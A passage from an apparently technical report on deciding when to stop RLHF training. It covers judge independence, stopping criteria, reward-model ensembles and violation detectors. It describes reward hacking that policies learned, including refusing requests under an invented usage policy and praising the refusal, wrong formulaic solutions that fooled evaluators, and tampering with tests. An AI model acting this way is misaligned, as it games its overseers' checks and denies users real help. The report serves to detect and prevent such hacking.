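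Their remedy was to leave out a random part of the criteria at each training step. On the medical questions, this raised the best score only from 31.2% to 31.5%, and its main effect was to reduce the later decline. Simply keeping the checkpoint from step 240 would have worked almost as well.

Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave judge models pairs of answers in which the better one was known, and recorded which pairs each judge got wrong. The errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for leading models that all came from Google. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. A leading model may therefore be good at auditing rewards from a small open-weight model but poor at auditing rewards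 from another leading model.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Hossain and colleagues' ten small judges had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading judges from three companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.4.

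A team can estimate the correlation between its reward model and its auditor from a few hundred comparisons with trusted labels. But these comparisons will mostly involve ordinary answers, and the two scorers' errors may be much more correlated on the strange answers that a policy produces late in a run.

The auditor should preferably also come from a different model family than the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge overrates models that are less accurate than it is, especially those from its own provider or family. If the judge would have made the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as right.

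Even a strong outside judge can score worthless answers highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on the verdicts of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train policies. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the larger model's score for the policy eventually fell, which would have triggered a sensible stopping rule. But the larger model's score rose to very high levels when the small judges reasoned before scoring.

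The policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss-120b was hardly an independent measure. But the strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that compares answers using GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. One policy with 8 billion parameters beat the benchmark's baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of the creative writing comparisons.

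A fall in an independent score is therefore a better reason to stop training than a rise is to continue. Anyone who read a few of these answers would have seen the problem, so a rule that relies on a judge model should also require a person to read a sample at every check.

### Fresh human comparisons

Bai and colleagues call it a rigorous test to have people compare copies of the policy from different points in training, but note that this can be slow and expensive. It also tests a definite prediction. In their reward model, if one answer scores Δ points more than another, people should prefer it with probability

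1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

If training has raised the score of every answer by one point, people should prefer the new answers about 73% of the time. If they prefer them only 60% of the time, the reward model's scores overstate the improvement. When Bai and colleagues ran such comparisons, people found that the policies had improved considerably, but their ratings did not match the reward model's predictions.

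Much of the expense comes from the number of comparisons needed to detect a decline. Suppose people compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, and the share who prefer the policy's falls from 60% at one check to 55% at the next. With 400 comparisons at each check, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 1,600, it is about 1.7 points, and the fall is unlikely to be chance. Six checks of that size would take 9,600 comparisons, about 15% of the number in Stiennon and colleagues' published dataset.

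People can also make errors that more comparisons won't correct. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If a policy learns to write such answers, its results in new comparisons may keep improving along with the proxy reward.

### From a score to a stopping rule

Once a team has chosen a measure, it must say what pattern of scores will end the run. The classical criteria come from Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998), which studied small neural networks trained on labelled examples. Prechelt tracked the error E on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training, so lower scores were better.

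One criterion uses the generalisation loss, the percentage by which the error exceeds its lowest value so far:

GL(t) = 100 × [E(t) / E_best(t) − 1].

Training stops when the generalisation loss, GL(t), exceeds a percentage chosen beforehand. GL(t) is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest error so far. If the lowest error is 0.20 and the current error is 0.21, GL(t) is 5%.

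Another criterion ignores the size of the change and stops training when the error has risen at s checks in a row. If k is the number of training passes between checks, this means

E(t) > E(t − k) > E(t − 2k) > … > E(t − sk).

Prechelt checked the validation error after every five passes through the training data. With either criterion, the result is the network with the lowest validation error, even if training continued past that point.

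A rule that stops a run after two successive declines can give a different result from one that stops it when the score falls more than 5% below its best. If higher scores are better and the checks give 60, 58, 59, 56, 57, 54 and 55, the percentage rule stops the run at the fourth check. The successive-decline rule never stops it, because the score never falls twice in a row. With scores of 60, 59.9 and 59.8, only the successive-decline rule stops the run.

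Prechelt's third criterion divides the generalisation loss by a measure of recent progress on the training data. It allows some loss while the training error is falling quickly, because further training often repairs it. This reasoning is dangerous in RLHF, where the counterpart of a falling training error is a rising proxy reward. Overoptimisation raises the proxy reward while quality falls, so the criterion would delay stopping when the team most needed to stop.

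The percentage criterion also needs adjusting, because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary and a 5% fall may mean almost nothing. A fixed drop in points, or in percentage points for a win rate, is a safer threshold.

Real error curves are jagged. One of Prechelt's had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began around pass 400. The lowest, at pass 205, was only 1.1% below the first deep minimum, at pass 45. Over 1,296 training runs, the slowest stopping criteria gave about 4% lower error than the fastest but took about four times as long. Prechelt therefore recommends fast criteria unless a small improvement is worth a lot of computing time.

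### EvalStop

EvalStop applies the successive-decline criterion to RLHF, with a patience of two. Zhang and colleagues reset the count of declines to zero whenever the score holds steady or rises, so a single check without a decline postpones the halt.

In the researchers' simulated cluster, about 80% of the jobs were RLHF. Quality peaked and then fell in 60% of these, and rose until the end in the other 40%, which the researchers call healthy. The simulator added random noise to the scores and gave the rule no labels to distinguish the two kinds of job.

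They compared EvalStop with a rule that ended every RLHF job at a fixed point and one that ended a job when its training loss levelled off. In the next table, precision is the share of halted jobs that were going bad, and recall is the share of bad jobs that the rule halted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed stopping point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
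| Levelling-off of the training loss | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed rule ends every RLHF job, so its false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF jobs must be 100%, but the published rate is 64.5%. The figures are consistent only if the rate also counts the other fine-tuning jobs on the cluster, which the rule did not stop. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, EvalStop's false-alarm rate would be roughly 2%, which is still very low.

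Training loss was a poor signal because it levelled off at about the same time in good and bad jobs. Held-out scores distinguished them much better, but the result depended on the settings. With a patience of one, EvalStop halted 127 jobs instead of 93, and with a patience of three it halted 57. Checking after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing, while checking every 15% saved 10% and checking every 30% saved less than 1%.

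The rule became gradually less accurate as noise increased. The bad jobs lost between 0.10 and 0.30. When noise on the same scale had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%. At 0.12, precision was 81.1% and recall was 69.6%.

Zhang and colleagues based the synthetic curves for the bad jobs on Gao and colleagues' results, and they say the main missing evidence is a test on records of real training. They also assumed that noise was independent across checks. The more serious omission is that the simulator included no healthy runs that stopped improving.

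### A healthy run that has levelled off

Many good runs improve for a while and then stay at about the same quality. After that, only noise makes the scores differ. If the noise is independent from check to check and no scores tie, every order of the scores is equally likely, so one can calculate the chance of a false alarm by counting the orders that would trigger one.

The scores from three checks can come in six orders, and only one, highest to lowest, has two successive declines. If all orders are equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is one in six. With six checks, 371 of the 720 orders have two successive declines somewhere and would trigger the rule, a chance of 51.5%. With ten checks, 2,806,759 of the 3,628,800 orders would trigger it, a chance of 77.3%.

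| Checks after levelling off | False alarm with a patience of two | False alarm with a patience of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |
| 30 | 99.5% | 64% |

EvalStop's usual spacing gives six checks over a whole run, and Yang and colleagues' spacing gives 30 over 600 steps. Frequent checks make a false alarm almost certain on a level run, although they looked like a clear advantage in the simulator because they caught bad runs earlier.

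A larger evaluation set doesn't help a rule that checks only whether each score is lower than the one before. It reduces the noise, but even tiny noise puts the scores in a random order. The team can fix this by requiring a minimum fall, for example that the score be at least three points below its best value at two checks in a row. A larger evaluation set then helps, because it makes chance falls of three points rarer. The team must set this margin carefully, since the best score so far is partly luck and repeated checks give noise more chances to cross any threshold.

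The harm from a false alarm depends on what the team does next. If the run has levelled off, stopping it loses no quality and saves computing time. Stopping does harm if the run would have improved again later, or if the team takes the halt as proof of reward hacking and discards a good reward model. After a halt based on two small declines, the team should describe the run as "no longer clearly improving", not "overoptimised".

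Stopping training at the right time does not fix a flawed reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve reasoning problems using a reward based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The paper notes that stopping based on validation accuracy can avoid the collapse but does not fix the underlying weakness. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse and let training continue.

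### Finding the reward level where more begins to hurt

A team can also use an independent measure in pilot runs to find how high the proxy reward can safely go. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this level the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. In later runs, the team would need to watch only the proxy reward, which training calculates anyway.

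One study trained GPT-2, a small language model, to supply the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The independent measure of quality was the average of six other text statistics, three for overlap with the human reply and three for variety.

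The researchers trained five policies on each reward alone and tracked the outside score. For both rewards, the score rose and then fell, and the reward value at the peak was the proxy point. The two rewards also affected each other, so the researchers fitted a surface to the results of all ten runs and took its highest point, which differed from the two separate peaks. This gave thresholds of 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent.

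Moskovitz and colleagues used these thresholds to adjust the weight of each reward during training, not to end the run. The adjustments brought each reward to its threshold and kept it near there. This produced better outside scores than ordinary training, and the scores held up better when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, but 10% is a large error here because the intent score ranged only from about 0.44 to 0.50 in the pilot runs.

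Finding the thresholds took ten runs of 8 to 10 hours each on one GPU, or 80 to 100 GPU-hours. Ten runs take little compute with GPT-2, but ten at the scale of Stiennon and colleagues' larger summarisation policy would take about 3,200 GPU-days. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds within a single run, which took about 20 hours. The search sometimes settled on a combination that was better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the range of workable thresholds was so narrow that the starting values may already have included a good one. Because the search chooses thresholds after seeing results, a team could fix only the search procedure in advance.

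The researchers chose statistics for the outside measure in this experiment that would rise and then fall as the rewards increased, to study overoptimisation. These statistics were not meant to represent human preferences. The experiment shows how to find a threshold, but it provides little evidence that people would prefer the resulting conversations.

A good test of a reward model before training can help a team choose which model to use, but it doesn't show at what reward to stop. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 reward models for mathematics and measured how far each one's proxy reward departed from true accuracy as best-of-n selection became stricter. This took more than 500,000 model evaluations per reward model. Existing benchmarks need much less computation but can be nearly useless for predicting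 overoptimisation. A test that compared human solutions with those of an unaligned GPT-4 explained at most 3% of the variation in overoptimisation, while tests with several right and several wrong answers from a variety of models explained up to 94%.

A proxy point, like a calculated peak, applies to only one reward model, and it can vary even between runs with that model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model, repeated the search several times and used the most conservative proxy point. This is sensible for a stopping rule, since stopping too late usually does more harm than stopping too early.

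## What does disagreement among reward models show?

A team can train several reward models and compare the scores they give to the same answer. If the scores differ widely, at least some of the models must be wrong. The team can run this check often because it requires no outside judge or new human comparisons. However, it can't reveal mistakes that all the reward models make, and a policy trained against the whole ensemble is likely to exploit those mistakes.

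### Building an ensemble

The method that takes the least compute is to fit several copies of one language model to the same comparisons with different random seeds. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models this way. The models differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order in which the model saw the data.

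Training each member on different data makes the ensemble more varied. A bootstrap, for example, trains each reward model on its own random resample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data, because reward models trained on less of it perform worse. A team can also start from different language models, ideally ones that were pretrained separately. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Few teams can afford to pretrain several models for this purpose, but they can use existing ones.

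At each check, the policy answers a fixed set of questions and every reward model scores every answer. The team calculates the variance of each answer's scores, then averages the variances.

Each reward model has its own zero point and scale, so raw scores must be adjusted before they are compared. Teams usually subtract a model's average score on held-out answers and divide by the standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that this may not be enough. One reward model may score every answer to a particular question too high, which adds to the measured disagreement but doesn't change which answer comes out best. If the starting model has answered each question several times, the team can remove most of this problem by subtracting each reward model's average score for those answers.

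### A penalty inside the reward

Coste and colleagues used their ensemble to supply the reward and compared three ways of combining its scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst case), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The next table applies these rules to two answers. Four reward models give answer A 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give answer B 1.5 points.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
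|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Answer A ranks higher under the mean because of a single high score, but answer B ranks higher under the other two rules, which are more conservative. A policy that exploits errors in one reward model therefore gains much less under those two rules than under the mean.

The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

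In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, the ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimisation, and taking the mean showed it only with noisy labels.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, and the final gold score was much lower.

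This was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in RLHF, and later comparisons have not settled which rule is best. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared policies trained on each kind of ensemble with the same rival policy, using GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness questions, the worst-case rule did better than the mean with Llama2-7B, losing 44.0% of its comparisons while the mean lost 49.2%. It did worse with Mistral-7B, losing 55.5% while the mean lost 40.3%. When Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, no rule clearly picked better answers than the mean. Their test could have detected only large differences, because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

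### An alarm outside the reward

Most published evidence on ensembles concerns the use of their disagreement inside the reward. It shows that a cautious reward can improve training, but gives little indication of whether rising disagreement is a good reason to end a run.

The two uses also interfere with each other. A variance penalty trains the policy to write answers on which the reward models agree, so disagreement tends to stay low whether the answers are getting better or worse.

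A team that wants to use disagreement as an alarm should therefore train against one reward model and use the others only at checks, much as it would use held-out reward models to audit a policy. Suppose the policy finds an answer that the training reward model overrates by three points and the other four score correctly. If all five would otherwise have agreed, the variance of their scores rises from 0 to 1.44, which the team can treat as a warning.

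If the reward is the mean of all five models' scores, an answer that one model overrates by three points gains only 0.6 points, whereas an answer that all five overrate by three points gains the full three. Training then favours errors that the models share. Averaging therefore improves the reward but makes disagreement among the models a less reliable warning that training is exploiting their errors.

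### Shared and private errors

A short calculation shows what disagreement measures. Let q be the true quality of an answer. Each reward model's score has an error with two parts, a shared part c that is the same for every member and a private part u that differs between them. Reward model j then gives the score

s_j = q + c + u_j,

and the mean score of the ensemble is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the private errors. The difference between one score and the mean is

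s_j − mean = u_j − ū.

Both the true quality and the shared error have cancelled out. Disagreement therefore depends only on the private errors, however large c may be.

If the private errors are independent of each other and of c, and all have the same variance, an ensemble of J reward models has

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] × Var(u),

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding reward models shrinks only the last term. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 1, the variance of the mean's error is 1.2 with five reward models and 1.02 with fifty, and it can never fall below 1.

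The next table gives five scores for an answer from early in a run and five for an answer from late in the run. The true quality would be unknown in practice.

| | Early answer | Late answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shared error | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Private errors | −0.5, +0.3, −0.2, +0.6, −0.2 | −0.1, +0.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| The five scores | 0.6, 1.4, 0.9, 1.7, 0.9 | 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
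| Mean score | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Variance | 0.156 | 0.004 |

The late answer is half as good as the early one, but its mean score is more than twice as high. Disagreement has fallen by a factor of 39, so an alarm based on it would not go off. The conservative rules would also rank the late answer higher, because the lowest score rises from 0.6 to 2.4 and subtracting half the variance barely changes the means.

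Reward models can easily share errors that come from the comparisons they were trained on. In the customer-service example, the labellers somewhat preferred answers that ended with an offer of further help. Every reward model fitted to their judgements would learn to reward the offer, whatever its seed. If the offer does nothing for customers, all five reward models make the same mistake, and their scores agree despite the error.

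Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such an error. Suppose all five reward models score every answer that contains an offer one point too high. They would give the same scores if they were accurate and those answers really were one point better, so every statistic calculated from the scores would also be the same. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

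### How much error do reward models share?

As Afrin and Shihab summarise it, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested bootstrap ensembles of reward models as a way to choose which answers people should label next. Choosing the answers with the most disagreement worked no better than choosing at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to error. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because the reward models were similar, as they all came from one language model.

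According to the same summary, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models that performed alike on their training data gave sharply different scores once optimisation had moved the policy away from that data. This is the best argument for using disagreement as an alarm, because a rise in disagreement can show when the policy has reached answers that the comparisons did not cover. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds performed better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even they did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors.

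More recently, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble can add little. They used a panel of four reward models from three model families to pick the best of 32 answers, with a separate reward model standing in for true quality. They estimated that the four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The panel overstated the chosen answer's quality 33% less than a single reward model did when one model wrote the answers, and 46% less when another did. It reduced the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

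The figure of 1.5 may be too low. If the separate reward model rates an answer one point too low, all four members of the panel seem to rate it one point too high, so its error looks the same as one the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that a second outside measure solves this if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. For each answer, the team calculates the gap between the panel's mean and each measure. The covariance of these two gaps across answers gives the variance of the panel's own error.

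Two such measures are hard to find. On school mathematics, the known answer can serve as one of them. On open-ended questions, the researchers used two outside reward models from different families, and their rankings of the answers had a weak negative correlation (−0.21). Without consistent measures of quality, a team can't measure the error its ensemble shares.

These tests selected among finished answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, published in January 2026, used an ensemble during training, though its members were language-model judges rather than reward models fitted to human preferences. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained to solve school mathematics problems. Four evaluators judged whether each answer was correct. One was the policy itself, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log probability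 they assigned to "Yes".

Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The ensemble only made the reward curve smoother. The policy had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted, even though the solutions were wrong.

The logarithm makes this result more telling, because it gives great weight to a single low probability. If three evaluators give an answer a 99% chance of being right and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is −1.16. If all four give it 50%, the reward is higher, at −0.69. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to raise every evaluator's probability. The reward can reach its maximum of zero only if all four probabilities reach 100%, so disagreement must disappear as a reward of this kind approaches its maximum, whether or not the answers are correct.

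### Answers unlike the starting model's

A related signal measures whether the policy's answers have become unfamiliar. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) developed it with a reward model of the same name, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, typically 128, and calculates the reward from that list. The model's training favours lists that predict human preferences and penalises any other information they keep about the answer.

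Each list is a point in 128-dimensional space. The researchers compared the points for the starting model's answers with those for answers written after RLHF. They also had GPT-4 label an answer as hacked if it was repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Most of the hacked answers lay far from the starting model's answers, while normal answers stayed close.

The 2024 paper measures this with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which takes three steps:

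1. Group the policy's answers into clusters of nearby points.
2. Measure the distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest answer of the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the CSI is 50. If ten of them later form a new cluster at a distance of 8 and the other 90 stay where they were, the CSI rises to 125. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

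Miao and colleagues also propose a stopping rule, which ends training if the CSI changes by more than ten times the average of all its earlier changes. They chose the number ten from experience and published no test of the rule. Its clear weakness is that it responds only to sudden changes. If the CSI grows by the same amount at every check, each change equals the average of the earlier ones, and the rule never ends training, however far the policy drifts. A sudden fall in the CSI would end training just as a sudden rise would.

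The follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the CSI with the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of the policy's answers that would be very unusual for the starting model. How unusual an answer is is measured by its Mahalanobis distance, which resembles a count of standard deviations, so a deviation of a given size is more unusual in a direction where the starting model's answers vary little.

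If the starting model's points follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, their squared distances from the average follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In 128 dimensions, the squared distance averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of the starting model's answers. The team counts the policy's answers that exceed that cutoff. The starting model itself should have a MOP of about 1%. A MOP of 20% means that a fifth of the policy's answers are of a kind the starting model would rarely write.

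The researchers tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. In a test with Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers from normal ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, which the CSI uses. The method depends on InfoRM, because outliers in the internal space of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

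The early-stopping experiment with Llama2-7B also used MOP to decide when to stop training. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model, and stopping early gave better win rates than a KL penalty. On two sets of questions, the early-stopped policy also did better than one trained with neither early stopping nor a penalty. This is direct evidence from RLHF that such a signal can improve on a full run. However, the paper doesn't report the MOP value that ended training, so another team could not copy the rule.

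GPT-4 both labelled the hacked answers and judged the win rates, so the errors it misses affect all of this evidence. The labels also cover only repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, so a fluent, relevant but false answer would have counted as normal.

The paper also tests a penalty on the distance itself and reports that MOP stayed low throughout those runs. As with a variance penalty, training had pushed the measured quantity down directly, so the win rates are better evidence that this penalty worked.

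### Setting a threshold before the run

MOP gets its cutoff from the starting model's answers, which exist before training begins. A team can calibrate a threshold for ensemble disagreement in the same way, without InfoRM and without assuming a normal distribution:

1. Have the starting model answer a large set of questions, say 10,000.
2. Calculate the variance of the reward models' scores for each answer.
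3. Record the value that only 1% of the answers exceed.
4. At each check, count the share of the policy's answers that exceed it.

With 1,000 answers per check, about ten, give or take three, would exceed the cutoff if the policy hadn't changed. A count of 30 would be very unlikely to come from chance. The team should first try the cutoff on fresh answers from the starting model to confirm that the share is close to 1%.

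Calibration of this kind shows when the policy's answers differ from the starting model's, but training is meant to change those answers, so a threshold of 3% might end every successful run. The team also needs pilot runs with an outside measure of quality to see how high the share climbs while quality is still improving, and should set the threshold above that level. As with a calculated peak, the team must start again if it retrains its reward models.

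Pilot runs can also show whether disagreement is worth monitoring. The team can collect trusted judgements of a few hundred answers, including some from a policy that trained for too long, and test whether the reward models' errors are larger on answers where the models disagree more. If the relationship is as weak as Gleave and Irving found, a disagreement threshold will mostly produce false alarms and missed failures. The same judgements also give a rough estimate of the error the models share, which the ensemble alone can't provide.

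Low disagreement is not evidence that a run is safe, because reward models also agree when they all make the same mistake. A stopping rule can reasonably use a rise in disagreement as grounds for a halt, but a low reading should not cancel a halt that another signal has triggered or replace a scheduled quality check.

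## What does a count of violations show?

Reward models can all give a high score to an answer that breaks an obvious rule. A team that can name such a fault beforehand can count how many of the policy's answers contain it. The count doesn't require a measure of overall quality, and anyone can check a flagged answer by reading it. However, it covers only the faults on the team's list, and the tool that finds them also makes mistakes.

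### Defining a violation

To count violations, a team needs a written rule and a detector that applies it. For the customer-service model, the rule might be never to promise a refund the company doesn't offer. The detector can be a search for fixed phrases, a program that runs the policy's code, a language model with a written prompt, or a person. The plan should name the rule and the detector, because two detectors can give very different counts for the same rule.

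A team can count the violations at each check, add them up over the whole run, or divide them by the number of outputs to get a rate. A count per check is simplest if every check uses the same number of outputs. The questions should preferably stay the same too, since harder ones can raise the count even if the policy hasn't changed. A rate allows checks of different sizes, but each check needs a minimum number of outputs, because one violation in 10 outputs is already a rate of 10%. A running total suits only rare, serious faults that a person confirms. If a detector wrongly flags 10 outputs at every check, the total reaches 100 after ten checks even if the policy never breaks the rule.

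Counting works best for faults that are either present or absent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacks by what the policy exploits. Hacks that tamper with tests or logs are easy to count because they leave a definite trace. Invented reasoning is much harder to count, because a made-up argument can lead to the right answer and look like a real one. Among surface habits, a stock phrase is easy to count, but answers grow longer by degrees, so a team would do better to track their average length than to count answers above an arbitrary limit.

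### Faults that nobody listed

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that was easy to count once someone thought to look for it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the colleagues investigating to check for those words too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

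The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing either word above answers to the same problem containing neither. Over training, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. A word count would have shown the rise during training, but nobody had a reason to list "goblin" as a violation.

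The investigation also shows two ways a word count can mislead. First, an average can hide a problem concentrated in one setting. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so an average over all responses would have made the problem look much smaller than it was in that setting. A team should therefore count separately for each major setting. Second, a count can include legitimate uses. OpenAI found several other overused creatures, including raccoons and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

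A team can search for unlisted faults by comparing how often each word and phrase occurs in the policy's answers and in the starting model's. With thousands of phrases, some will become more common by chance or for good reasons, so a rise should prompt someone to read the answers, not end the run automatically. If they find a real fault, the team can add it to the list for the next run.

### Setting a limit when the detector makes mistakes

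Suppose a team checks 500 outputs at a time with a detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean outputs. If all 500 are clean, it will flag 10 on average. The team decides to halt the run if the detector flags 20 or more. If the detector's errors are independent, a clean batch will trigger a halt about 0.3% of the time.

The next table shows how often the same limit would halt the run if the policy did break the rule and the detector caught 80% of violations.

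| True share of violations | Average number flagged | Chance of a halt at one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 13.9 | 7% |
| 3% | 21.7 | About two thirds |
| 5% | 29.5 | 98% |

At a true rate of 3%, the 500 outputs contain 15 violations, of which the detector catches 12 on average. It also wrongly flags about 10 of the 485 clean outputs, so nearly half of the flagged outputs are clean. About one check in three misses the 3% violation rate. With 2,000 outputs and a limit of 60, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.2%, and the chance of catching a 3% violation rate rises above 99%. These figures apply to a single check, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every further check.

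The team can also estimate the true rate from the number of flags:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate).

With 20 flags in 500 outputs, this gives (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a group of outputs with trusted labels.

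The calibration set has to be large. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 500 clean outputs, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. At 3.5%, a limit of 20 would halt training at about 30% of checks on a policy with no violations. Testing the detector on 5,000 clean outputs would narrow the range to roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. The starting model can supply the clean outputs, once people have read the flagged ones and confirmed that they break no rule. That model may produce too few violations to measure the catch rate, so the team will also need examples written by people or taken from a pilot run that went on too long.

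### How accurate are real detectors?

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) measured how well six language models could detect reward hacking without special training. Each model estimated the probability that an output was a hack, for 5,021 outputs from six public datasets. With a cutoff of 50%, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. At those rates, Flash Lite would flag about 11 of 500 clean outputs, and GPT-5 Nano would flag about 176. A limit of 20 flags would therefore be sensible with Flash Lite but useless with GPT-5 Nano, which would exceed it even if none of the outputs were hacks.

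Detectors also missed more hacks in two datasets of long transcripts in which a model used tools over several turns. The catch rates of four stronger models were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these transcripts than on the other datasets. The datasets differed in several other ways, so tool use may not explain the whole drop. If the catch rate in the worked example fell from 80% to 55%, the chance of noticing a 3% violation rate at one check would fall from two thirds to about one third.

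The form of the transcript also affects how well a detector works. When Quan and colleagues removed the policy's reasoning from the transcripts, a small detector became better at distinguishing hacks from clean outputs and a stronger one became worse. Extra training improved the small detector on five of six datasets left out of its training, but made it much worse on the sixth. The plan should therefore specify the detector's version, prompt, cutoff and input format, and the team should test that exact combination on outputs like those the detector will check.

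The team should also keep its own copy of the detector if it can. The provider of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the six models, withdrew it from the public interface before Quan and colleagues had finished their tests. If that happened during a training run, the team would have to switch detectors, and the old limit would no longer apply.

A detector can lose accuracy during training if its output is used in the reward, as a second quality score can. The detector that counts violations should therefore not be part of the reward.

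People can correct many of the false positives by reading the flagged outputs, and the stopping rule can be written to count only the violations they confirm. Reading 20 outputs takes little time. Confirmation matters most when a fault is so serious that a single case should halt the run. Without it, a detector with a 2% false-positive rate would almost certainly halt the run at the first check of 500 outputs. People should also read a random sample of the outputs that the detector passed, because the flagged outputs don't show what it missed.

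### When the count is zero

Finding no violations doesn't show that the policy never breaks the rule. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

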